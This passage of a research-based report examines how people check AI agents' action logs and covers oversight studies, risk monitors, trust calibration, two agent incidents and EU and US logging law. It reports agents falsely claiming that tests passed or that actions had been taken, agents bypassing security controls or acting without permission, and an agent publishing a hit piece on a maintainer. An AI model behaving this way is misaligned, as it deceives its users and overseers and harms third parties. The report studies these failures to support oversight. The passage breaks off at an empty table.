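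That rise is still a warning for designers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks caused it. They placed the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. A mark based on another party's record, such as the mail company's delivery log, would be better evidence, but the study didn't test one.

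The experiment may also have understated the value of a good display. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which could have reduced the difference in results between displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

Participants found omissions especially hard to check. One participant could confirm individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly. A user trying to check an AI's statement "I did not open your bank account" has the same difficulty.

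### How people check agents at work

In those studies, the researchers told people to look for errors. At work, people decide for themselves how closely to look. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They mostly reviewed the results afterwards, and many used shortcuts:

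- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed show how the first two can fail. Agents often skipped steps they had announced, and one reported that tests had passed when it hadn't run any. A developer who opens the test results instead of relying on the agent's report would catch the false claim.

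Trusting the agent is riskier on unfamiliar subjects, because the reader is least able to recognize a mistake there. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Some developers were much stricter. One approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. This takes a lot of work, since an agent asked to fix one fault may change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again. Most developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it safer to skip live monitoring. The interviews therefore don't show how people would supervise an agent that works for hours.

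In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers in the Philippines use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention while Cline planned the work. Once it began to produce code, two of them looked away from the screen. Another said "I'm not reading all of that" when faced with the results.

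Afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. But Cline had produced the correct spreadsheet by the end, and an engineer doesn't need to know the number of functions. The study shows that the engineers took in little, but it doesn't show whether they would have missed a serious fault.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners reported paying more attention when the work was important or risky. Several interviewees in the same study skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. Saving attention for risky work is sensible if people can tell in advance which work is risky.

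People may not be able to find errors in a record of an AI's actions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 types of agent failure drawn from Reddit posts. Users expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a major step without permission, and reporting actions that never took place. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they were judging written scenarios, so the ratings don't measure how often people notice such failures in practice.

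The same study suggests that memory is a poor substitute for a record. Only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure of this kind before reading any scenarios, and the failures they recalled covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, users collectively recognized all 23 types from experience.

People can also fail to catch an agent's errors when they supervise it live. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centered on a plan, but people's ability to stop the remaining ones did not improve as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized a risky moment as one that needed their judgment.

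Users have more time for that judgment if they read the record afterwards, but by then it may be too late to prevent harm. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, notes that agents move fast and work across many systems, so a small mistake can quickly have wider effects. If the woman discovers a week later that the agent sent her gym the wrong date, she may already have missed the deadline to cancel.

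### Records that consumers could already open

Professional developers have unusually strong reasons to check an agent's work, so earlier products give a better idea of what other people do with a record. Smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo keep a history of voice recordings that the owner can play and delete. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) found that owners rarely used the speakers' privacy controls. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin et al., 2019) surveyed owners and found that most had never reviewed their recordings and many did not know that the company kept them.

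In secure messaging apps, two people can compare a security code to make sure that nobody is intercepting their messages, which is closer to comparing the hashes of two logs. Vaziripour and colleagues (2017), in *Is That You, Alice?*, asked pairs of people to confirm that they were really talking to each other. Few managed to compare the codes when the researchers had only warned them about the danger, but most succeeded once the researchers had explained the comparison.

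Both examples are older than today's agents, and people may care more about an agent that can spend their money. But the examples suggest that few people will read a history page hidden in a settings menu, and that software should compare hashes for users.

### Showing only the steps that matter

One way to give readers less to check is to leave out routine steps. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 recorded tasks in which agents had searched or used websites. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps, about 25%, were needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts.

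The software HANSEL picks out the pages that an agent's answer relied on, reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the evidence. If a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searches the wrong city, the user can see the mistake on the page and correct the search there. HANSEL found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant.

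Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people. It reduced the time and effort they needed for tasks they completed correctly, but this result doesn't show whether they missed fewer errors.

This kind of selection also works less well for checking claims about what an agent did not do. HANSEL selects pages that support the answer. A visit to the woman's bank would not help cancel her gym membership, so the software could leave it out as irrelevant. To check the claim about the bank, she needs a display that selects steps with possible consequences, such as logins, payments, deletions and messages.

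Mittal and colleagues propose organizing the display around what the user asked for and how she expected the agent to do it. The instruction "don't touch my bank account" could then have its own heading, with any related actions underneath. They also suggest showing screenshots or short video replays as evidence after a task. They have not tested these displays with people.

### Linking statements to log entries

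A report could also link each statement to its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents software that turns an agent's session into a graph linking the agent's claims to the actions, files and checks that support them. The paper demonstrates the software on examples from data analysis and coding but does not test it with readers.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose treating claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. "I edited the file" would need a link to the edit, while "All tests pass" would need a link to the test run that verified it. If the log contained no such run, the interface could mark the claim as unverified, so the reader would see the gap without having to search the log.

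Even with a link, the reader has to judge whether the entry supports the statement. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, the new interface linked each requirement to its evidence, but participants still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. A warning about a missing link might work better, because the reader would have less to interpret.

### Different views of one record

A single display is unlikely to suit everyone who needs the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends separate views that refer to the same underlying entry. For the email to the gym, they might look like this:

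| Reader | What the view would contain |
|---|---|
| The woman | What the agent sent, when, and what she can still change |
| The agent's developer | Every step, error and tool result |
| An auditor | The permissions and rules in force, and who approved what |
| The gym | The email it received, on whose authority the agent sent it, and how to ask for a correction |

If an action has the same number in every view, the woman and the gym can confirm they are discussing the same email without the gym seeing her mailbox search. The recommendation comes from a review of 63 public papers and documents, with no data from users.

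The paper also warns against asking for approval at every step, because people tire and start approving automatically. It recommends asking only when an action is consequential, hard to reverse, or affects other people, or when the case is uncertain. The request has to come before the payment is made or the message is sent, because approval afterwards can't prevent either.

### Software that reads the record for the user

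Software can check every entry in a record without lapses in attention. Dai and colleagues' ledger comparison caught a far larger share of altered records than a human panel, which noticed only about a third. A consumer product could run a similar comparison after each task and alert the user only if two records differed.

*CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for signs of trouble while an agent operates a computer. It tracks how much effort the agent is using, the content of its reasoning and changes on the screen, and combines them into a running risk score. The monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a limit, which the researchers set using successful runs. They built it partly because the agent's own report that it had finished was unreliable when a run had failed.

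In *CURA*'s tests, alarms sent 38 runs to a more powerful AI overseer, which rescued 23 of 70 failures. The tests did not measure how people respond to the alarms. *CURA* predicts that a run is going badly, which is different from finding a false statement in the final report.

False alarms could make such software useless even if it is fairly accurate. Basu's receipt checker, NabaOS, caught about 87% of planted false statements and wrongly flagged 4% of clean answers. If one answer in 100 contained a false statement, then among 1,000 answers the software would catch about 9 of the 10 false ones and wrongly flag about 40 of the 990 clean ones. More than four out of five alerts would be wrong, and many users would probably learn to ignore its alerts.

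If no alert appears, the software may have found no mismatch, or it may have had no second record to compare. To make clear which, it could show a short message after each task, such as "Your mail company's log matches this report" or "We had no other record to check this against."

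## What records do to misplaced trust and misplaced fear

A message such as "Your mail company's log matches this report" will reassure most people, but whether that reassurance is justified depends on what the agent did. A useful record leads people to correct beliefs about what an AI did and did not do. Trust that follows the facts is *calibrated*, but making people more trusting or more wary in general can move them away from the truth.

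In the gym membership case, the woman told the agent not to touch her bank account. Four outcomes are possible:

| | She believes the agent opened her account | She believes it did not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent opened it** | Justified suspicion | Misplaced trust |
| **The agent did not open it** | Misplaced fear | Justified trust |

When a user wants an agent to do something, such as send an email, misplaced trust means believing the agent did it when it did not. ChatGPT encouraged this mistake when it falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation.

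### How a record can calm people and mislead them

Suppose 1,000 people give their agents the same instruction, and in 100 cases the agent opens the bank account anyway. The provider then adds a history page, but the page never lists visits to banks because the provider's harness doesn't record them. The invented numbers below compare the effects of that page and the banks' own login histories.

| | No record | Provider's history page | Banks' login histories |
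|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced fear, among the 900 whose accounts the agent left alone | 300 | 90 | 45 |
| Misplaced trust, among the 100 whose accounts it opened | 40 | 85 | 10 |
| All mistaken people | 340 | 175 | 55 |
| Everyone who thinks the agent opened their account | 360 | 105 | 135 |

The history page would look like a success in most surveys, even though it more than doubles the number of people who wrongly trust the agent. Misplaced fear falls by more than two thirds, and the number of mistaken people almost halves. The number who think the agent opened their account falls to 105, very close to the true figure of 100, but only 15 of those 105 people are right.

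A better test is to compare how often people suspect the agent when it opened the account and when it did not. Without a record, 60% suspect it when it did and 33% when it did not, a difference of 27 percentage points. With the history page, the figures are 15% and 10%, a difference of 5 points. With the banks' records, the difference is 85 points. An experiment can measure this difference only if it includes both cases where the AI misbehaved and cases where it did not.

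### Missing steps in an AI's reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how people react when part of an AI's explanation is missing. Each of 800 participants in the United States saw a picture of a social situation, a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added a made-up detail.

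Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the AI from 1 to 7. The last column of the table counts people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust | Missed the error and relied on the AI, when its verdict was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 | Not applicable |
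| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 | 42% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 11% |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 2.22 | 9% |

The figures in the last column come from the paper's appendix and conflict with its main text, which gives 27.5%, 14.5% and 13.0% for correct and incorrect verdicts together. The appendix gives 35% for missing steps with incorrect verdicts, so the combined figure can't be as low as 27.5%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but missing steps have the worst result in both versions.

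People who missed an error trusted the AI about as much (3.12) as people who had read sound reasoning, while those who noticed an error trusted it less (1.99). Many participants seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict was correct and 27% did if it was incorrect. The woman may judge her agent's log the same way, since she has little reason to wonder what it left out if her membership ends on the right date.

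Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors in the AI's explanations. They reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "without doubt" and in 50.4% of those with words such as "might", but their trust in the AI was about the same in both cases.

These were moral arguments, not action logs, and some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. Omissions from a log are probably even harder to spot. A careful reader may notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it, but a four-entry log that omits the bank visit still looks like a complete account of canceling a membership.

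Six AI models had similar trouble, finding between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. In a further test, asking a model specifically whether a necessary step was missing raised its detection rate from 31% to 90%, but it then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations, up from 20%. A second record avoids this trade-off because software can compare the two lists for differences.

### Explanations, sources and warnings

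Explanations can reassure people without helping them find mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who used AI for tasks such as choosing a car or looking up medical information. It distinguishes three things that researchers often treat as one: whether users suspect an answer is wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it.

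In one of the studies they cover, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. Links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. By this reasoning, an agent's account of why it emailed the gym would help the woman less than a link to her mail company's delivery log.

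General warnings had weak and mixed effects. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who did not. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more promising and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A notice such as "This log does not include pages opened on our servers" would be closer to such a description than "The agent can make mistakes."

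Only six of the 18 studies in the review's table examined whether people checked an answer, and only two examined whether they were suspicious of it. People who rely less on an AI after a warning may have found its errors or simply become more distrustful.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) tested a more specific warning on 418 people in the UK. Each participant judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One group received only basic information beforehand, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result.

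The researchers compared participants' trust with six measures of the AI's performance. Relative to basic information, the warning changed how closely trust in individual predictions matched three of the six measures. It had no detectable effect on trust in the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for differences such as people's general willingness to trust AI. The particular predictions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions matched performance, compared with about 3% for the introductory information.

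Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, although their statistical models for this question did not give reliable results. Participants also had little chance to learn, because nobody told them which predictions were right. A record that confirmed or contradicted an agent's report after each task would give users that feedback.

### Relief after seeing Google's records

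Google's My Activity page lists a person's activity, including searches, videos watched and use of Google Maps. It records the user's behavior, not an AI's, but research on it shows how people react when a company opens its records to them. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) asked 153 people in the United States how concerned they were about the amount of information Google collected. They then had the participants explore their own page for two minutes, answer questions about up to nine entries, and rate their concern again.

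After viewing a page of the data Google held about them, 40% of people were less concerned, 45% were as concerned as before and 15% were more concerned. The page contained more data than expected for 35% of them, so some people may have become less concerned even though they learned that Google held more data about them than they had thought.

Some of the relief may have been reasonable, since My Activity lets people delete entries and turn off collection, and some may have feared they had no control. But only 37% planned to change any settings. The page also has no information about privacy risks, so it gave participants no grounds to think the data was harmless.

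If people were responding to what the page contained, those with long histories should have felt less relieved than those with short ones. Farke and colleagues found no clear link between the number of stored activities and later concern, though with only 153 participants they could have missed a small effect. Without a control group, they also couldn't rule out that some people might have given a lower answer simply because they were asked twice. Anyone who began at "extremely concerned" could only move down the scale.

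One participant in five suspected that the page did not show everything Google collected. They had identified the same problem that the woman who has only her agent's log faces.

The study can't show whether the relief was justified, because a level of concern is not right or wrong in the way a factual belief is. A researcher could learn more by asking questions with checkable answers, such as "Did Google store the route you took last Tuesday?"

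### Phones that listen and reports that alarm

The long-lived belief that phones secretly listen to conversations may be a misplaced fear. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called it a "persistent rumor" in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018). He helped test it in *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), which studied 17,260 Android apps and, as TechTarget reported, found no evidence that any of them secretly turned on the microphone and sent out recordings.

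TechTarget's *Risk & Repeat* adds that the researchers did find apps that recorded video of the user's screen and sent it to other companies. A record of microphone use alone would have been accurate and comforting, but it would have left its readers unaware of the screen recordings. The finding about listening also covers only the apps the researchers tested, so it is strong evidence against widespread listening but doesn't rule out listening on some phones.

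Sometimes a record causes alarm. On the MacRumors forum, the user Sheepish-Lord found the Apple Intelligence Report in the iPhone's settings, along with a notice that it might include personal messages, and was shocked that Apple would be "this aggressive". Another user found it "a bit creepy". Others replied that Apple provides the report for transparency and that the phone creates it without sending it to Apple. A few forum posts can't show how common this reaction is, but Apple could easily put what those replies explained next to the notice.

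### Honest pictures with incomplete histories

Experiments with *provenance labels* come closer to testing verifiable records. These labels use signed data in a picture or video file to show where it came from and how it has been edited. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested them on 595 people in the US and UK. Participants rated nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated the same posts again with provenance labels.

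Because the researchers knew which posts were honest, they could measure whether the labels moved people towards the truth. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with a claim about each picture, and the researchers calculated:

correction = |first rating − right answer| − |second rating − right answer|

Suppose a claim is true, so the correct rating is 5, and a participant lowers her rating from 4 to 3. The correction is 1 − 2 = −1, which means the label moved her one point further from the truth.

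About half of the participants saw a feed that marked some labels as incomplete or invalid. An incomplete history usually means that someone edited the file with software that does not support the standard. An invalid one means that someone tampered with the history. The table gives the average changes for this feed.

| State of the history | Trust in honest posts | Trust in misleading posts | Correction for honest posts | Correction for misleading posts |
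|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 | −0.45 | +0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 | −1.24 | +0.57 |

Only the normal labels moved people towards the truth about both honest and misleading posts. The other two made people doubt both kinds of post, much as the hypothetical history page reassured people regardless of what the agent had done.

Some of that doubt was reasonable. Evidence of tampering is a good reason to be careful with a picture, even if the picture turns out to be honest. The loss of trust after an incomplete history is harder to justify, because an ordinary photo editor could have caused the gap. Each result depends on very few posts, but in a direct comparison, an honest news article lost about half a point more trust when its history was marked incomplete than when it had a normal label.

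Feng and colleagues did not explain the three states beforehand, because real users would probably get no explanation either. They concluded that people confuse the credibility of a picture with the credibility of its history. A user could make the same mistake with an agent's log by taking a valid signature as proof that the agent told the truth, or a missing receipt as a sign that it misbehaved.

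Missing receipts will be common while few services issue them, so a bare "incomplete" mark could frighten many people whose agents did nothing wrong. A product could reduce this risk by stating what is missing and why, as in "Harbor Bank does not share its login history with us, so we could not check this claim."

### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

In early 2026, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook attracted worldwide attention. Agents appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding religions and writing manifestos against humans. Readers could see every post but could not reliably tell whether an agent had come up with it, a person had told the agent to write it, or a person had posted it directly.

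Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, and no checks to distinguish an AI from a simple script. Wiz also found the agents' access tokens exposed, and anyone with a token could post as that agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Three days after its first article, Fortune (2026) reported that a Wiz researcher had gained the ability to change existing posts. Readers therefore could not rely on the public record to show who had written a post or what it had originally said.

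Researchers studying Moltbook had to work around uncertainty about who was behind each post. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) analyzed posts without confirming that every account belonged to an AI. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents that seemed to run by themselves from those prompted by people. The most dramatic material came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of human prompting. Agents that seemed to act alone mostly commented directly on posts rather than joining longer exchanges, and an agent almost never returned another's comment.

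This is good evidence that many people overestimated what the agents were doing by themselves. But timing can't show who was behind any one post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent to start a religion and then leave it to post on a regular schedule, which would make the agent look independent.

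To settle the question for a given post, a reader would need the text the model received before writing it, including the relevant settings and any message from the owner. A copy held by the model's provider would be better evidence than the owner's log, and a hash could link the model's output to the published post. If an agent used a model on its owner's computer, no provider would have a copy. Public checkpoints of the site's posts would have exposed later changes to them, but not who originally wrote them.

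### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent's account published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the account, crabby-rathbun, had proposed a small change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because an AI had evidently written it. The account replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

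The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes Shambaugh's investigation of the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. With help from a reader, he collected its public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up alone, so Shambaugh took it as good evidence that an agent was running by itself. He acknowledged that it did not show whether someone had told the agent to attack him. An agent given that one instruction at the start could have left the same trail.

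The agent's own account was no help because, in one comment, it mentioned advice from its operator but also implied that it had deployed itself. The operator then came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's published statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a "not" is missing.

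The operator shared a file that defined the agent's personality. It included instructions such as "Don't stand down" and allowed the agent to edit the file. The operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote it. Shambaugh also warned that the file and the statement might be invented.

He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an AI. These estimates are sensible, but he had no log of the agent's activity outside GitHub, so he had to rely on clues such as writing style and the shape of the apostrophes.

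Three records together could probably have settled the matter:

- **The model's input:** copies, held by the model's provider, of the text the model received when it wrote the attack. An order from the operator would appear there, unless the harness had shortened the conversation and dropped it.
- **The operator's messages:** a complete log of the session up to the attack, with checkpoints stored elsewhere, to cover anything the harness had dropped.
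- **The personality file:** dated versions that show whether the agent or a person made each change.

The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider had the whole history. An investigator would first need to find the right company, and would need records from every company to show that no model had written the post.

Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people think. Either someone can now cheaply order an attack on a stranger, or an agent can start one unprompted, and he considers both alarming. The difference still matters for deciding what to fix. Better limits on what agents may publish without approval would address an unprompted attack but would do little to stop an operator who wanted one.

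### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people a verifiable record of an AI agent's actions and then measured both misplaced trust and misplaced fear. Such an experiment may exist, but the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table do not include one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest, because their participants judged both right and wrong results from an agent. But the record was partly the agent's own account, and the display that made people more confident did not help them catch more errors.

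A suitable experiment could use the gym case with a simulated mailbox and bank. Each participant would ask an agent to cancel a membership without touching the bank account. The researchers would decide at random whether the agent really sent the email and whether it opened the account. The agent would always report that it had sent the email and left the account alone. Participants would then see one of five displays:

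| Display | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Report only | The agent's message and nothing else |
| Placebo | A detailed history page with no information about the email or the bank |
| Provider's log | A list of steps that leaves out any visit to the bank |
| Independent records | The mail company's and the bank's records, compared with the report |
| Independent records with a gap | The mail company's record, and a notice that the bank's is unavailable |

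The placebo would show how much a record reassures people just by its appearance, which the My Activity study couldn't measure. The notice in the last display would show whether people treat a missing record as bad news.

Participants would estimate the chance that the agent had sent the email and the chance that it had opened the account, both before and after seeing the display. The researchers could score each estimate with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A participant who gave a 20% chance that the agent had opened the account would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it had and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it had not. The researchers should report the two situations separately, since an average could hide a rise in misplaced trust.

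They should also record what people do, such as opening the log, calling the bank or contacting the gym again, because someone may say she is worried and still do nothing.

The experiment would need many more people than most studies of agents have had. For each display, it would need about 350 people whose agent had opened the account to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misplaced trust from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need about 350 people per display whose agent had not opened the account, for a total of about 3,500 people across five displays. Recruiting that many would be expensive but feasible online, where Park and colleagues recruited 800.

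Participants in a short test know they are being asked for their judgment, so they would probably check more carefully than they do at home. A second study could run for several weeks, with an agent that misbehaves only once. It would show whether people still open the record after twenty uneventful tasks, and whether an automatic message reaches those who don't.

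## Legal duties, access rights and the privacy cost of keeping records

Lawmakers already require some records, whether or not those records correct what people believe about their agents. A law can require a company to keep a log without giving the person described in it the right to read it. Once the log exists, other people may demand, buy or steal it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on logs, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring of its product after sale, or to monitoring by the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system. The article does not list helping users check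 what happened as a purpose.

Article 12 mostly does not specify what the log must contain. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Paragraph 6 of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Deployers must also tell people when using certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, but neither article entitles those people to a copy of the log.

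High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that cancels a gym membership is in neither group. The woman has no logging duty herself, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

The duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. The amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

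The same amendment lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. The Office now supervises most systems whose model and product come from the same company, which would include consumer agents such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. A user can complain to the Office, but the Office may use the data it collects only to apply the Act, so she cannot obtain her own log this way.

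### Unfinished standards

Companies will look to technical standards to decide what to log. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as an international standard with common requirements and an information model for logging events. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the AI Act directly. Both were still unfinished in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote.

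iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. The draft entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the date due. Lateness of this kind was one reason for the postponement. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the lawmakers wrote that delayed standards and national frameworks had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

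### State laws in the United States

The main US state laws on frontier AI do not give users a record either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, have similar requirements, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The reports and audits concern the developer's safety practices, not what an agent did for a particular customer.

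State privacy laws are more useful to an individual. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can ask larger businesses for the specific personal information they hold, which should cover much of a saved conversation. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, add a right to learn how a business used such technology in a significant decision about a person, such as one on a loan or a job. Both rights apply to information a business already has and don't require it to log an agent's actions.

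### What a person can request in Europe

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right of access to their personal data. A person can ask an organization whether it holds data about her, get a copy, and learn why the organization holds the data, how long it plans to keep the data and who has received the data. The first copy is normally free. The organization has one month to respond, and two more if the request is complex.

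An agent's log linked to a user's account is very likely personal data. If the woman lives in the EU, she could write to the provider and to each company that might hold a second record.

| Company | What she could request | What it would help her check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Stored conversations, tool calls and memories, and when and why staff opened them | The agent's report and the provider's own conduct |
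| Her mail company | Delivery records for the message | "I sent the cancellation" |
| The gym | The email it received and her membership record | Whether it closed the account |
| Her bank | Dates of logins and the devices used | "I did not open your bank account" |

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice supports users who ask about staff access to their data. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who had also worked there, wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The court held that he could learn when and why they had done so. He could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and that need had to be weighed against the employees' own rights. A chatbot user could use the same reasoning to request information from an internal log of who opened her chats.

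The right of access covers only data the provider holds. If the provider never recorded staff access, or has already deleted the chat under its retention settings, it has nothing to hand over. It can also withhold parts that would harm other people's rights, such as a stranger's details in an email the agent read. The user can't confirm that the reply is complete, although a data protection authority can investigate and fine a company that conceals data. The risk of a fine makes a formal reply better evidence than a chatbot's assurance, but the reply is not a substitute for an independent record.

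Employees can also use the right of access. The worker in the earlier example, who was accused of deleting a client's files, could make an access request to the employer that holds the agent's log instead of relying on its goodwill.

### Explanations of decisions

*Article 86* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives a person a separate right to ask a deployer to explain what part an AI system played in a decision about her and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision was based on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank that refused her a loan because of an AI credit score might owe her an explanation, but the company behind her agent would not owe her one for emailing the gym.

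artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. AlgoSoc is less hopeful, because Article 86 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already has an equivalent right. The Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right somewhat in 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough.

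An explanation tells a person why a decision went against her, but it doesn't list events, and she still depends on the deployer for the explanation's accuracy.

European law does require a record for the affected user in a related area, content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a person's post must send them a statement of the facts, the rule it applied, any use of automation, and how to appeal. *Record Sufficiency* tested the format of the public database of these statements against ten questions that a good decision record should answer. The format covered four fully, two partly and four not at all. In 18 of 25 real statements, the free text did not explain why the item broke the rule. These numbers are rough because a language model did the coding, though the author checked it, and users may receive more detail than the database contains. Still,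 a legal duty to supply a record evidently doesn't ensure that the record is informative.

Nobody has imposed a comparable duty for agents' actions. AI safety researchers, companies and officials from several countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and recommended that developers provide audit interfaces that users themselves can open, but the recommendation is not binding.

### Why a regulator's log may not settle a user's question

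In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers when a log can settle a yes-or-no question about what an agent did. He argues that the log's entries must identify the legally relevant kind of event, such as a transfer of protected data, and record the relationship on which the answer depends, such as whether one piece of text came from another. He applies this to four questions, adapted here to the gym case.

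| Janssen's question | In the gym case | What a simple action log lacks |
|---|---|---|
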